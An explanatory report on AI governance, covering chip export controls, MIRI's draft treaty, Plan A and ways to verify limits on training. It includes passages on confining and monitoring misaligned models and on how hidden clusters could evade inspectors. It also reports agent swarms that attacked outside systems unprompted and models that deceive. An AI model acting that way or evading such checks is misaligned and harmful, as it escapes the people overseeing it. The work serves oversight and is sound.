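| American policy | Ratio in 2027 | Ratio in 2030 if Chinese chipmaking struggles | Ratio in 2030 if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell China remote access through American cloud companies | 7 | 5 | 3 |
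| Enforce strict controls on chips and remote access | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Rhodium Group calculates that strict enforcement would double the 2027 ratio, from six to twelve. This fits Grunewald's estimate that almost half of China's compute is smuggled or rented. At the 7.5-fold annual growth assumed earlier, a doubling equals about four months of growth. That could matter a great deal if developers used the time to solve a specific safety problem, but they might use it to build the next model. The time could also matter more if AI begins to improve itself rapidly, which is the main reason some supporters want strict controls now.

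The argument that controls harm cooperation draws on the same table. If Chinese chipmaking succeeds, strict controls will leave the American lead at five to one in 2030, not much above the three to one expected under a policy of selling access. Huang and other critics say that tighter controls hasten that success by forcing China to become self-reliant. If China had its own complete supply chain, it would no longer depend on the few companies that make compute easy to control, and a future treaty would have to rely on Chinese inspectors or Chinese consent. The critics' argument is weakened by the Chinese government's decision to turn away most H200s even when the United States was willing to sell them. China evidently wants self-reliance whatever the United States does, though the earlier bans may be the reason.

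Controls may also make China trust the United States less. Chinese officials can easily see them as a way to preserve an American lead, which is how the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, greater enmity between competitors increases the danger.

So far, the controls haven't stopped the two governments from talking. The November rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and they still reportedly agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI. That is evidence against the strongest version of the objection, but agreeing to unspecified guardrails commits neither government to much. A harder test would be whether China would accept limits on its training runs while the United States still refused to sell it the chips to catch up.

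## Whether an agreement to limit AI could be checked

If the United States and China agreed to limit their training runs, each would want to know whether the other was complying. In 2022, a commenter on Critch's June essay complained that they knew of no concrete process that would end as clearly as a pivotal act. Two groups have since proposed one, MIRI in a draft treaty published in November 2025 and the AI Futures Project in a July 2026 plan for a negotiated slowdown, called Plan A.

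### A treaty that stops training at 10^24 operations

Aaron Scher and three colleagues on MIRI's Technical Governance Team wrote the draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Its members would promise not to build artificial superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can predict before training whether a model will have that ability, so the draft limits training compute. It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, which is a hundredth of California's threshold and a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train V3. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the datacentre. People could keep using existing models, including the 50 to 100 that already exceeded the limit in mid-2025, but could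 not retrain them with more than 10^23 FLOP.

Inspectors could check these limits only if they knew where the chips were. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a facility that its government had declared. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Governments would update their registers every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before anyone moved AI chips. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the datacentre, and members could not normally sell any to countries outside the treaty.

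The draft also restricts research that would make training much cheaper, let developers spread it over many unmonitored sites, or lead to better AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal.

An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the treaty by consensus. A member that suspected a breach could demand an explanation within five days, then ask for a "challenge inspection". The host country would have to open the site within 24 hours. But the council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so as drafted either country could veto an inspection of its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its own spies, or on what the draft calls Protective Actions. These include sabotage by hackers and military strikes on datacentres, and they may target countries that never joined.

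The treaty has no end date. In the accompanying paper, Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once researchers have a years-long record of solving alignment problems, experts agree that their methods work, and a cautious, globally monitored project is ready to build the technology, but the treaty text includes none of these conditions. A country could leave with a year's notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large clusters, and the other members could still attack it if it then tried to build a superintelligence.

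### A slowdown that ends with AI in charge of the weapons

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents Plan A as a story, describing year by year what would happen if the American government made good decisions and every other government behaved as usual. The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. One of its writers told Axios' *First look* (2026) that they want development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

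The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, summarises it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. Under the plan, the United States and China take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to datacentres that each side can audit. Companies continue training better models there, under a capability limit that the two governments raise together. In the mid-2030s the companies stop at about the level of the most gifted humans. Guards, restricted data links and other AIs keep these models confined while the models work on alignment. Around 2040, once everyone is very sure that the AIs are aligned, governments give them the final say over nuclear weapons and similar powers but continue to make ordinary policy themselves, and no one builds a superintelligence until after this handover.

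| | MIRI draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | The US and China, which press everyone else to join | The US and China, then others in return for shared benefits |
| Limit | Fixed ceiling on training compute, which officials can revise | Ceiling on capability, which rises until the mid-2030s |
| Chips | Existing stock under monitoring, with a possible cap on new ones | Stock keeps growing in audited datacentres |
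| Research | Much of it banned | Slowed, and open to outside scrutiny |
| Pivotal outcome | Nobody can train a dangerous model on unmonitored hardware | Aligned AIs stop anyone from starting a catastrophe |
| Weakest requirement | Speed | Durability |

The MIRI draft is weakest on speed because it mainly controls training, which is enough only while existing models can't do much AI research by themselves. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that models could not yet do this. They warned that if models became able to, inspectors would have to supervise how people use them, which is more intrusive and might be impossible. Developers now use AI for much of their research, so the draft is probably less adequate than when it was published. According to the draft, the political will to adopt it does not yet exist.

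Plan A can start later, but the deal then has to survive while both countries acquire far more powerful AI. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, considers a breakdown of the deal a bigger danger than secret projects. Alexander notes that New START, the last Soviet-style arms control treaty between Washington and Moscow, expired in 2026. If Plan A collapsed in 2036, both countries in the deal would have enormous datacentres and AIs as able as the best human researchers. Plan A's partial remedy is to ensure beforehand that each side can destroy the other's newest computers.

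The team behind Plan A sees a 5 to 20% chance that it or something like it will happen, according to Rodriguez and Cox's notes to a podcast about the plan. Critch's 2023 estimates implied at least an 11% chance of a major international effort, which is about equally pessimistic. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even if Plan A goes ahead.

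The two proposals are not strict rivals. The AI Futures Project currently advises pausing AI research as soon as possible and then negotiating either Plan A or MIRI's treaty (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). If China seems determined to race regardless, the project advises the United States to resume research as slowly as it can without losing.

### Finding the chips

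Both plans depend on compute because frontier AI requires it. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief for policymakers, calls compute one of the most promising things to check. Governments would first find out how many AI chips exist and where they are. To do this, they would compare chipmakers' sales records with what owners declare, look for unusual power use, study satellite images and inspect suspicious buildings.

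Scher and colleagues calculate how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach the banned 10^24 FLOP, and propose a timetable for finding the clusters.

| Size of cluster, in H100s | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Target for registering all such clusters | Difficulty of finding them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | Easy |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | Probably easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Unclear |
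| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Difficult below this size |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Difficult |
| 1 | 32 years | Never | Not attempted |

For most site sizes, the deadline falls just before an owner could finish a forbidden training run. The largest sites could finish one in an afternoon, so inspectors would have to be there when the treaty took effect. The timetable also conflicts with the treaty text, which gives governments 120 days to declare every cluster above 16 H100s.

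Cottier and Bye's satellite study of Huawei's Horinger datacentre, the best recent test of measuring a site from outside, could estimate the datacentre's computing power only to within a factor of about four. This method is ready to use for large datacentres, but small clusters need better ones. For example, a chip could answer signals from servers at known locations, and the delay would show roughly how far away it is. *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, an undated call for proposals, still invited applicants to build a comprehensive prototype.

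The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. Tracing without Chinese cooperation has so far been far less successful, as the wide range of smuggling estimates shows. But Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If 1.5% of those stayed hidden, the hidden 30,000 would be about enough for a 100-day training run of 10^26 FLOP.

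A secret project of that size would be more dangerous under MIRI's treaty than under Plan A, because it could exceed the treaty's limit a hundredfold while nobody else advanced. Under Plan A it would have to compete with legal projects that kept growing, and the AI Futures Project calculates that it would need more than a decade to start an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. But *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges "substantial uncertainty" about this modelling and says that team members had different intuitions.

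### Telling training from ordinary use

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are doing. Most of the chips will be running existing models for customers, which both plans allow. Training a large model spreads the work over thousands of chips, which have to exchange huge files of numbers to stay synchronized, while a model that only answers questions sends out little more than text.

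Inspectors could therefore remove the fastest links between racks of chips and limit the speed of the others. At 10 megabytes a second, for example, a rack would take about 28 hours to send one full update for a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte per parameter. In normal training, racks exchange updates many times an hour. The equipment is simple, but researchers have done little work on how much the limit would slow a determined developer at frontier scale, so the limit needs testing before a treaty could rely on it.

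A further safeguard would be to erase each rack's memory regularly and reload only approved models. The hardware firm Amodo Design describes its work on this in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. In an initial test, its engineers took about 24 hours to provably erase one rack, and apparently left more than 100 terabytes untouched. Keeping permanent storage outside the racks might cut the time to about 43 minutes. Until someone shows that this works, memory wipes would interrupt ordinary services too much.

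The startup Lucid Computing is testing several such methods together on servers with H100 chips. A government-funded team of attackers controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. This provides better evidence than a developer's own demonstration, but Amodo Design gives no error rates for Lucid's testbed or for its own system.

### Checking what a datacentre declares

Speed limits and wipes make forbidden training harder but don't prove that none took place. Inspectors could get stronger evidence by recording a datacentre's network traffic and rerunning some of its computations.

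*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a way to check a datacentre's traffic without handing it to a foreign government. Network taps on every cable between the AI chips and the outside world would compute a hash of everything that passed, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters the data. The inspecting country would receive only the hashes, while the datacentre's owner kept the data. An auditor could later pick a moment at random, ask for the original data, and compare its hash with the recorded one to check that the owner had not changed it.

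A separate computer would then feed the recorded questions to the declared model and compare its answers with the recorded ones. In *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, this computer releases only a report in a format both sides have agreed on. The only parts both sides must trust are simple analogue ones that they can take apart and inspect, so neither has to trust the other's processors.

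Auditors would need to repeat only a small share of the answers. If they checked one in a thousand, chosen at random, the chance of missing all *n* false records would be 0.999^*n*, which is 37% for a thousand false records and 0.7% for five thousand. If the rules also capped the compute behind each answer, a few thousand false records could hide very little training.

This calculation assumes that repeating the same work always gives exactly the same answer. In practice, chips may round numbers slightly differently. The AI company Thinking Machines reports that software that avoids this is about 5% slower. Even a low rate of false alarms could be a serious problem. If one in ten thousand honestly reported answers failed to match, and auditors checked a million a day, they would have a hundred apparent violations to investigate a day.

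The equipment seems affordable. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps on a datacentre's outside connections would cost less than 0.01% of its price, or under $1 million for a $10 billion site. Traffic between the chips inside is much heavier, so taps there would cost more and would probably have to cover only a few links at first. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the verification hardware as a whole would cost several billion dollars initially, plus perhaps 0.1 to 1% of the cost of each new datacentre.

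The system is still at an early stage. Amodo is building a pilot on a single rack of Nvidia's H200 chips. According to the developers of *Fides*, an open-source test version, Amodo has also graded the 17 pieces of engineering that the approach needs, rating four as active, six as not started and seven as not on track. Alexander expects the technology to take one or two years, which looks optimistic given those grades.

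Checking a declared training run is harder than checking a model's answers. In the discussion of *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, one participant recommended starting with answers and auditing finished models until methods for checking training are ready. MIRI's treaty would need a way to check training sooner, because it allows medium-sized runs. It relies on inspectors who read the code and data before a run and can request copies of the model during it. Any competent engineer could do this for a small number of runs, provided the owner shows the inspectors everything.

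Cryptography may one day remove the need to reveal anything, but for now this is a research idea. A zero-knowledge proof shows that somebody carried out a computation correctly without disclosing its contents. The Institute for Progress's *Faster AI diffusion through hardware-based verification* calls these methods "egregiously expensive" for AI. In a small experiment in 2026, proving one step of a tiny model took over a million times as long as running it. At a million times, proving only one word in a billion would add 0.1% to a datacentre's work. But each proof may have to cover all the preceding text, and for a text of 10,000 words, the extra work would then be ten times everything else the datacentre does.

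Another idea is to seal each chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that reports what the chip has done. Some current chips can confirm what software they are running, but Scher and colleagues doubt that this feature would withstand a government that owned the chip. They think a version that could withstand one might be developed in two to five more years.

Few people work on ways to check such an agreement. About 40 people attended a 2026 workshop on preparing these methods for a treaty, according to *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* offered between $2 million and $10 million in total, less than a hundredth of the lowest cost estimate for the first hardware. Governments could therefore speed up the work considerably at little cost, but money can't guarantee that a method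 will survive attack by another state.

### Inspectors and informants

Human inspectors need the least new technology. Inspectors from the United States and the former Soviet republics made hundreds of site visits in the first years after the START I missile treaty took effect in 1994. Each American nuclear power plant has two resident government inspectors. An inspector inside a building can tell at once whether it is a large datacentre, so visits are a good way to settle suspicions that other methods raise. The obstacle is political, as the Executive Council's veto over challenge inspections shows.

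Informants could reveal sites that nobody suspects. MIRI's draft would void any contract that stopped employees from reporting a breach, and would offer them and their families asylum. MIRI estimates that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and quotes David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who would trust fewer than 150 people to build a frontier model with a huge budget. A government building one in secret would need some of those people or have to train others, and the disappearance of experts from public work might attract attention.

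Informants would be useful extra protection, but a treaty could not depend on them. If a secret project employed 500 people and each had an independent 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year would be 92%. But people in a closed society do not decide independently, and a threat to their families can keep all of them quiet at once. The Soviet biological weapons programme stayed hidden for years despite its huge staff.

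### Military secrets, cheap research and surveillance

Armies and intelligence agencies own clusters far above 16 H100s and will not want foreigners inside them. MIRI's draft would let sensitive sites use more automatic monitoring and fewer visits, although it acknowledges that other members may think this unfair. Systems that release only hashes would help. The riskiest part is the computer that repeats the work, since it needs access to the model. If engineers could limit leaks from it to a kilobit a second, copying out a trillion-byte model would take about 250 years, but a valuable new training method might fit on a page and leak in under a minute.

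*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack 2025) says that detailed rules for AI inside weapons face "severe political challenges". A limit on training is easier to accept because inspectors only have to establish that a military datacentre is not training a large model, and don't need to know what the army does with the models it has. A government might still refuse these inspections, and under the strict assumption one exempt datacentre would be enough to defeat the treaty.

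Research that needs little compute is harder to deal with, because monitoring datacentres would not reveal it. The compute needed for a given ability has historically fallen by two-thirds each year. At that rate, without a ban on research, inspectors would have to lower the 16-chip limit to about five chips after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute requirement sevenfold by itself.

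Plan A's critics say it does too little about this. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one of them called for criminal penalties for spreading new training methods. Kokotajlo replied that such a ban would also make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but he was open to it if there were political will. Another participant defended the plan, arguing that about 90% of progress in methods depends on large-scale computing. A third asked what would happen if Chinese and American researchers worked in each other's laboratories and one discovered an extremely efficient method. Both governments would then know it, and each could use it in secret.

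Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* argues for openness because everyone could then see which lines of research are frightening and stop them. Openness helps if the world reacts in time, but it also lets anyone who won't stop learn the dangerous methods. MIRI would rely instead on interviews, employment records and auditors inside high-risk organisations. These measures might restrain large laboratories, but MIRI concedes that a small group working on a new kind of AI might need only ordinary computers. Neither plan can be depended on to stop people who are determined to continue, which is a good reason to treat both as ways of gaining time.

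Some readers of Plan A called chip monitoring an "Orwellian dystopia". Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that people in Silicon Valley often mistake ordinary regulation for tyranny. At first, the rules would affect companies and universities much more than private citizens, few of whom own half a million dollars' worth of AI chips. But if more efficient methods pushed the limit down to a single chip, governments would have to monitor home computers or stop enforcing the limit. Scher and colleagues say that monitoring consumer hardware might not be possible and would be wrong in any case, which is partly why they want to restrict research. Their treaty would mean supervising several thousand researchers so that governments don't have to supervise everyone.

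### Whether a treaty would be gentler than an act

Both plans give most of the power to two governments. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China could amend the treaty by themselves, while other members could only make recommendations. Alexander describes the other countries in Plan A as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". MIRI replies that without a treaty, between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. Two rival governments with vetoes would be better than that, since each could stop the other from abusing the system alone, but nothing would stop them from agreeing to abuse it, for example by keeping useful AI from countries that displeased them both.

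In 2022 Yudkowsky asked who would run Critch's network of pulse emitters and what it would do to countries that refused to take part. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would run the system, and a country that built a forbidden AI could face sanctions, then sabotage, then bombing. The draft cites the attacks on Iran's nuclear sites as a precedent. The targets, other people's AI hardware, would be much the same as in the plan Critch had rejected.

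The rules for attacking them are different. Unless the matter was urgent, a member would have to try other measures first. It would also have to publish its reasons and the conditions for stopping, limit harm to civilians, and stop once the danger had passed. It could not annex territory or change the government. Because everyone would know these rules in advance, a developer could avoid an attack by obeying them. A company's rivals would not have that option if the company kept its plan secret.

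The safeguards against misuse are weaker than they look. The Executive Council reviews each attack, but it decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself. The threat of attack is also much less credible against these two than against anyone else. Members promise not to retaliate for a justified strike, but neither power could count on that promise if it bombed the other's datacentre, since both have nuclear weapons. Between them, the treaty would depend mainly on each continuing to believe that a superintelligence would kill its people too. The treaty could also coerce a small country that never signed it as much as a pivotal act would.

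## What AI companies promised and what they did

MIRI's treaty and Plan A would both need two rival governments to act. A company can restrain itself without either government's approval, and since 2023 the leading developers have signed several sets of voluntary pledges. Outsiders have checked how well the companies kept them, though mostly by reading what the companies published.

### The White House pledges of 2023

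Seven companies made eight promises to the White House in July 2023, none of which required a company to stop training a model. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed a year later. They promised to search their own models for dangers, share information about risks, protect the weights of unreleased models, reward outsiders who found flaws, label AI-generated sound and images, publish what their models could and couldn't do, study harms to society, and use AI on problems such as climate change.

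*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators. It scores all 16 companies on documents they had made public by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each of the 480 cases separately. They agreed on 363, and the whole team discussed the rest.

The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, and Apple scored lowest with 13%. The companies that signed first averaged 69%, against 45% for those that joined in September 2023. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' practices already matched the pledges better, a selection problem that also affects studies of treaties.

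Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. (The paper's results section gives 22.9%, but the individual scores it reports fit only the 17% in its summary.) Eleven companies scored zero, and only Anthropic described a programme for detecting insider threats. But some of the eleven hardly develop models of their own, and companies have good reasons to keep their security measures secret. Of the eight promises, protecting weights probably matters most for ending the acute risk period, because a thief who copies a frontier model becomes a capable actor whom no agreement covers.

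A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. The companies had promised to publish their work for only one of the eight pledges, so some may have done more than their scores reflect. Scores may also overstate what a company did. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there.

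### Promises to stop

Sixteen companies went further at the Seoul summit in May 2024, signing the text recorded in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to publish a safety framework setting out how it would assess severe risks and what level of risk it would not accept. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the number of signatories later grew to 20, and the frameworks were due by the Paris summit in February 2025.

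At least ten of the original sixteen companies had published a framework by March 2025, judging by *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. The ten include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, counted and rated the frameworks. It credited OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with addressing the dangers that safety researchers worry about, including models that deceive their developers, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*.

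The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a red line. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company should delay a dangerous model until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk, or until it no longer has a lead over competitors.

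A company can defend such a clause, because stopping alone may only hand the lead to a more careless developer. But if every leading developer has one, all of them can keep going even when each would prefer that they all stop. The clause also restrains developers least in a close race, when none has much of a lead to use up by slowing down.

At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, companies made two more voluntary commitments, to share anonymised statistics on how people use AI and to test their models in more languages. Like the governments' declaration at the summit, these pledges have little to do with catastrophic risk.

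### The grades for 2026

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, published the fourth edition of its index in July 2026. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence collected up to 3 June. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey the institute sent to the companies.

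| Company | Score on White House pledges, end of 2024 | Framework promised in Seoul | Overall grade, July 2026 | Grade for existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | Published | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | Published | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 77% (Google) | Published | C | D |
| Meta | 67% | Published | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | Did not sign | Signed as Zhipu.ai, none published | D− | F |
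| Alibaba | Did not sign | Did not sign | D− | F |
| xAI | Did not sign | Published | F | F |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | Did not sign | F | F |
| Mistral | Did not sign | Signed, no full framework | F | F |

The industry as a whole was weakest on existential safety, which covers a company's plans for controlling AI that could threaten humanity. The reviewers called the existing efforts "entirely inadequate" and objected that much of the work aims to detect a misbehaving model, and that detecting one does not prevent the harm.

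The index also covers who inside a company could stop a launch. OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, and at Google DeepMind it is unclear whether anyone could halt a release without the executives' consent. xAI has no procedure linking bad test results to the decision to release a model. Under these conditions, enforcing even a strict written threshold depends on a few executives who are also responsible for revenue.

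The Future of Life Institute is not a neutral judge, because two of its ten indicators for information sharing are whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. This probably lowers some companies' scores by a few points, but it can't explain the overall ranking, because the same three companies also lead in most of the other areas.

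Neither audit can show how a company behaves when a test goes badly a week before a launch. Scores based on documents favor companies that write well about safety, and a company can raise its score just by publishing more. According to the index, several developers published fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached, which suggests that the law now prompts more of this publication than the Seoul pledges do. Finding out whether the law also changes what engineers do would require access inside the companies.

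### Racing without pivotal acts

Critch expected developers to race less if they had no pivotal-act intentions. Since he wrote, no leading developer has announced a plan to destroy its rivals' hardware, but the leading developers have still raced each other.

Some of the evidence that AI companies are racing comes from their own policies. A clause that lets a developer relax its precautions because a competitor hasn't taken them permits racing by definition. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warns in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) of a "race to the bottom" driven by commercial incentives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees about the incentives and describes a handful of companies racing for market share and investors' money. These motives don't depend on fear of an attack on a datacentre.

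The record since 2022 fits Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which commercial rivalry is enough to keep a race dangerous. It doesn't show how much worse the race would have been if the companies had also been planning to wreck one another's chips.

Amodei believes that competition can also push companies toward responsible practices, an idea he calls the "Race to the Top" and explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). When Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, it attracts job candidates, and Amodei asks those who accept to tell the companies they turned down that the practice was the reason. He says that other companies then become much more interested in it. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

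Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the bargain is a poor one. He argues that Anthropic's example induces other companies to copy its pace as well as its precautions, and he considers even the industry's best precautions far too weak. The weakened pause pledges support his point about copying, because if companies copy one another's good practices, they can also copy retreats from them.

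### Whether trying to win comes close to a pivotal act

A developer may reject pivotal acts and still believe that it has to be first. A commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, reconstructs the reasoning with invented figures. If things have an 80% chance of going well when your company builds the technology quickly, and a 60% chance when a rival does, then stopping alone lowers the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points. This argument resembles the one for pivotal acts that Critch rejected in 2022, but is milder. Both leave out the possibility that everyone stops.

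Amodei rejects this description of Anthropic's plan. He writes that the race to the top does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. But he also writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". In an earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he imagines democracies cooperating with one another while using supply chains and export controls to wall themselves off from autocracies. The Decoder, a technology news site, found "Cold War logic in AI clothing" in that essay.

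This plan is not a pivotal act by the definition used since 2022, because several governments would carry it out publicly and legally, and they would deny a rival new chips rather than destroy the ones it has. A lead also wouldn't end the acute risk period unless the leader used it to stop everyone else. But the plan would affect the rival in the same way as a secret plan for sabotage. Critch thought developers would race harder if they learned that whoever came first would decide everyone's future, and a government can draw that conclusion from an export ban too.

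*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react if the Americans gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, gives one indication. It quotes Chinese experts who interpret even Amodei's call for a slowdown as an attempt to contain China and preserve American dominance. The newspaper shows what Beijing wants people to hear, which may differ from what its officials believe. Still, a government that talks this way in public will find it harder to accept an American proposal for mutual restraint.

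### The turn towards pacing

By July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that all three made their support conditional on well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time under identical terms that everyone could check. None offered to go first or defined what would start or end a pause. Later that month, employees of the leading companies asked the US government to support developing tools for pacing AI, as Fortune (2026) reported.

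In his September essay, Amodei went beyond setting conditions and gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems that summer without anyone asking them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but no better aligned swarm could take over the entire internet.

He also explained how the extra time would be used, which many proposals for a pause leave out. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models then could barely act or deceive, and studying them to learn about alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from. He therefore thinks "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

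The essay sets out three steps, in rough order of difficulty: each company admits outside evaluators, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei notes that parts of the second step are legally difficult and need government support, since competitors can't freely agree to hold back a product.

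Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed on the day the essay appeared and promised to admit evaluators too, in a reply quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026). Karpf was more skeptical because Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. He also did not think the industry should regulate itself. His suspicion is reasonable, because a slowdown that keeps every company in its current position would benefit the leader. Companies further behind will therefore want someone other than Anthropic to set the pace, though the proposal may still be sound.

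### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator works for an outside organisation but has roughly the same access as an employee. Evaluators check whether the company follows its own safety rules, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

Anthropic has since given this access to six people from METR. Under the terms in its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups. These groups publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

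Embedded evaluators improve on both the audits and the government institutes. An auditor who reads a framework learns what a company intends, and an institute usually receives a model after training. An evaluator working inside the company can notice that a team skipped a step, or that a model misbehaved during training and nobody reported it. For two companies, embedded evaluators provide part of the detection that a distributed process needs.

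Voluntary arrangements that give evaluators access provide no enforcement. An evaluator who discovers a dangerous training run can write a report, but the company's executives decide what to do next. The company could also end the arrangement, just as it weakened its pledge to pause. In November Amodei therefore asked for a law that would require such access.

### Five principles for a law

*Part 2* proposes that federal legislation on frontier AI include at least five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing. According to the details quoted by Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a company would have to assess the risks whenever it began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or outside bodies they license, would test the models.

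The government could also block a release, a training run or a model's internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. It would have to follow a defined procedure, to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. This would fill the largest gap in current laws, which give almost nobody the power to stop a model before it is finished. Lifland supports the power but expects officials to face disputed judgment calls, because nobody yet knows how to measure such risks well. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas and does not want compliance to shield a company from lawsuits.

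The speed limit is a waiting period. For the first 60 to 90 days after a company finishes a significantly more capable model, it could not use that model to improve later ones. People would have some time to study each generation before the company used it to help build the next.

Anthropic has started to follow parts of this outline, although no law requires it. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. It has also delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the delay will last at least six weeks, that no security incident prompted it, and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. Rojas (2026),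 in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that more than 100 technical staff are moving from capabilities work to projects such as alignment during the delay.

Some readers doubted that the delay was real. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might just have finished a round of pretraining and be moving on to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a public deception. METR's staff are better placed to settle this than either commenter, if their agreement lets them see the schedule.

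### How much time the measures gain

Lifland reports that six weeks without pretraining will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

The estimate comes from the AI Futures Project's mathematical model of how AI speeds up AI research. The forecasters run it with a range of guesses about uncertain quantities, change one policy at a time, and compare when the simulated AI reaches each milestone. The pretraining delay has a small effect because Anthropic's staff and existing models keep finding better methods and running experiments in the meantime, so the company can make up most of the lost time when pretraining begins in January. Lifland thinks the model understates the delay slightly.

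A waiting period does more, because it delays the use of each new model in building the next. The table gives estimated delays if companies kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress. The last column comes from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), and the others come from Lifland.

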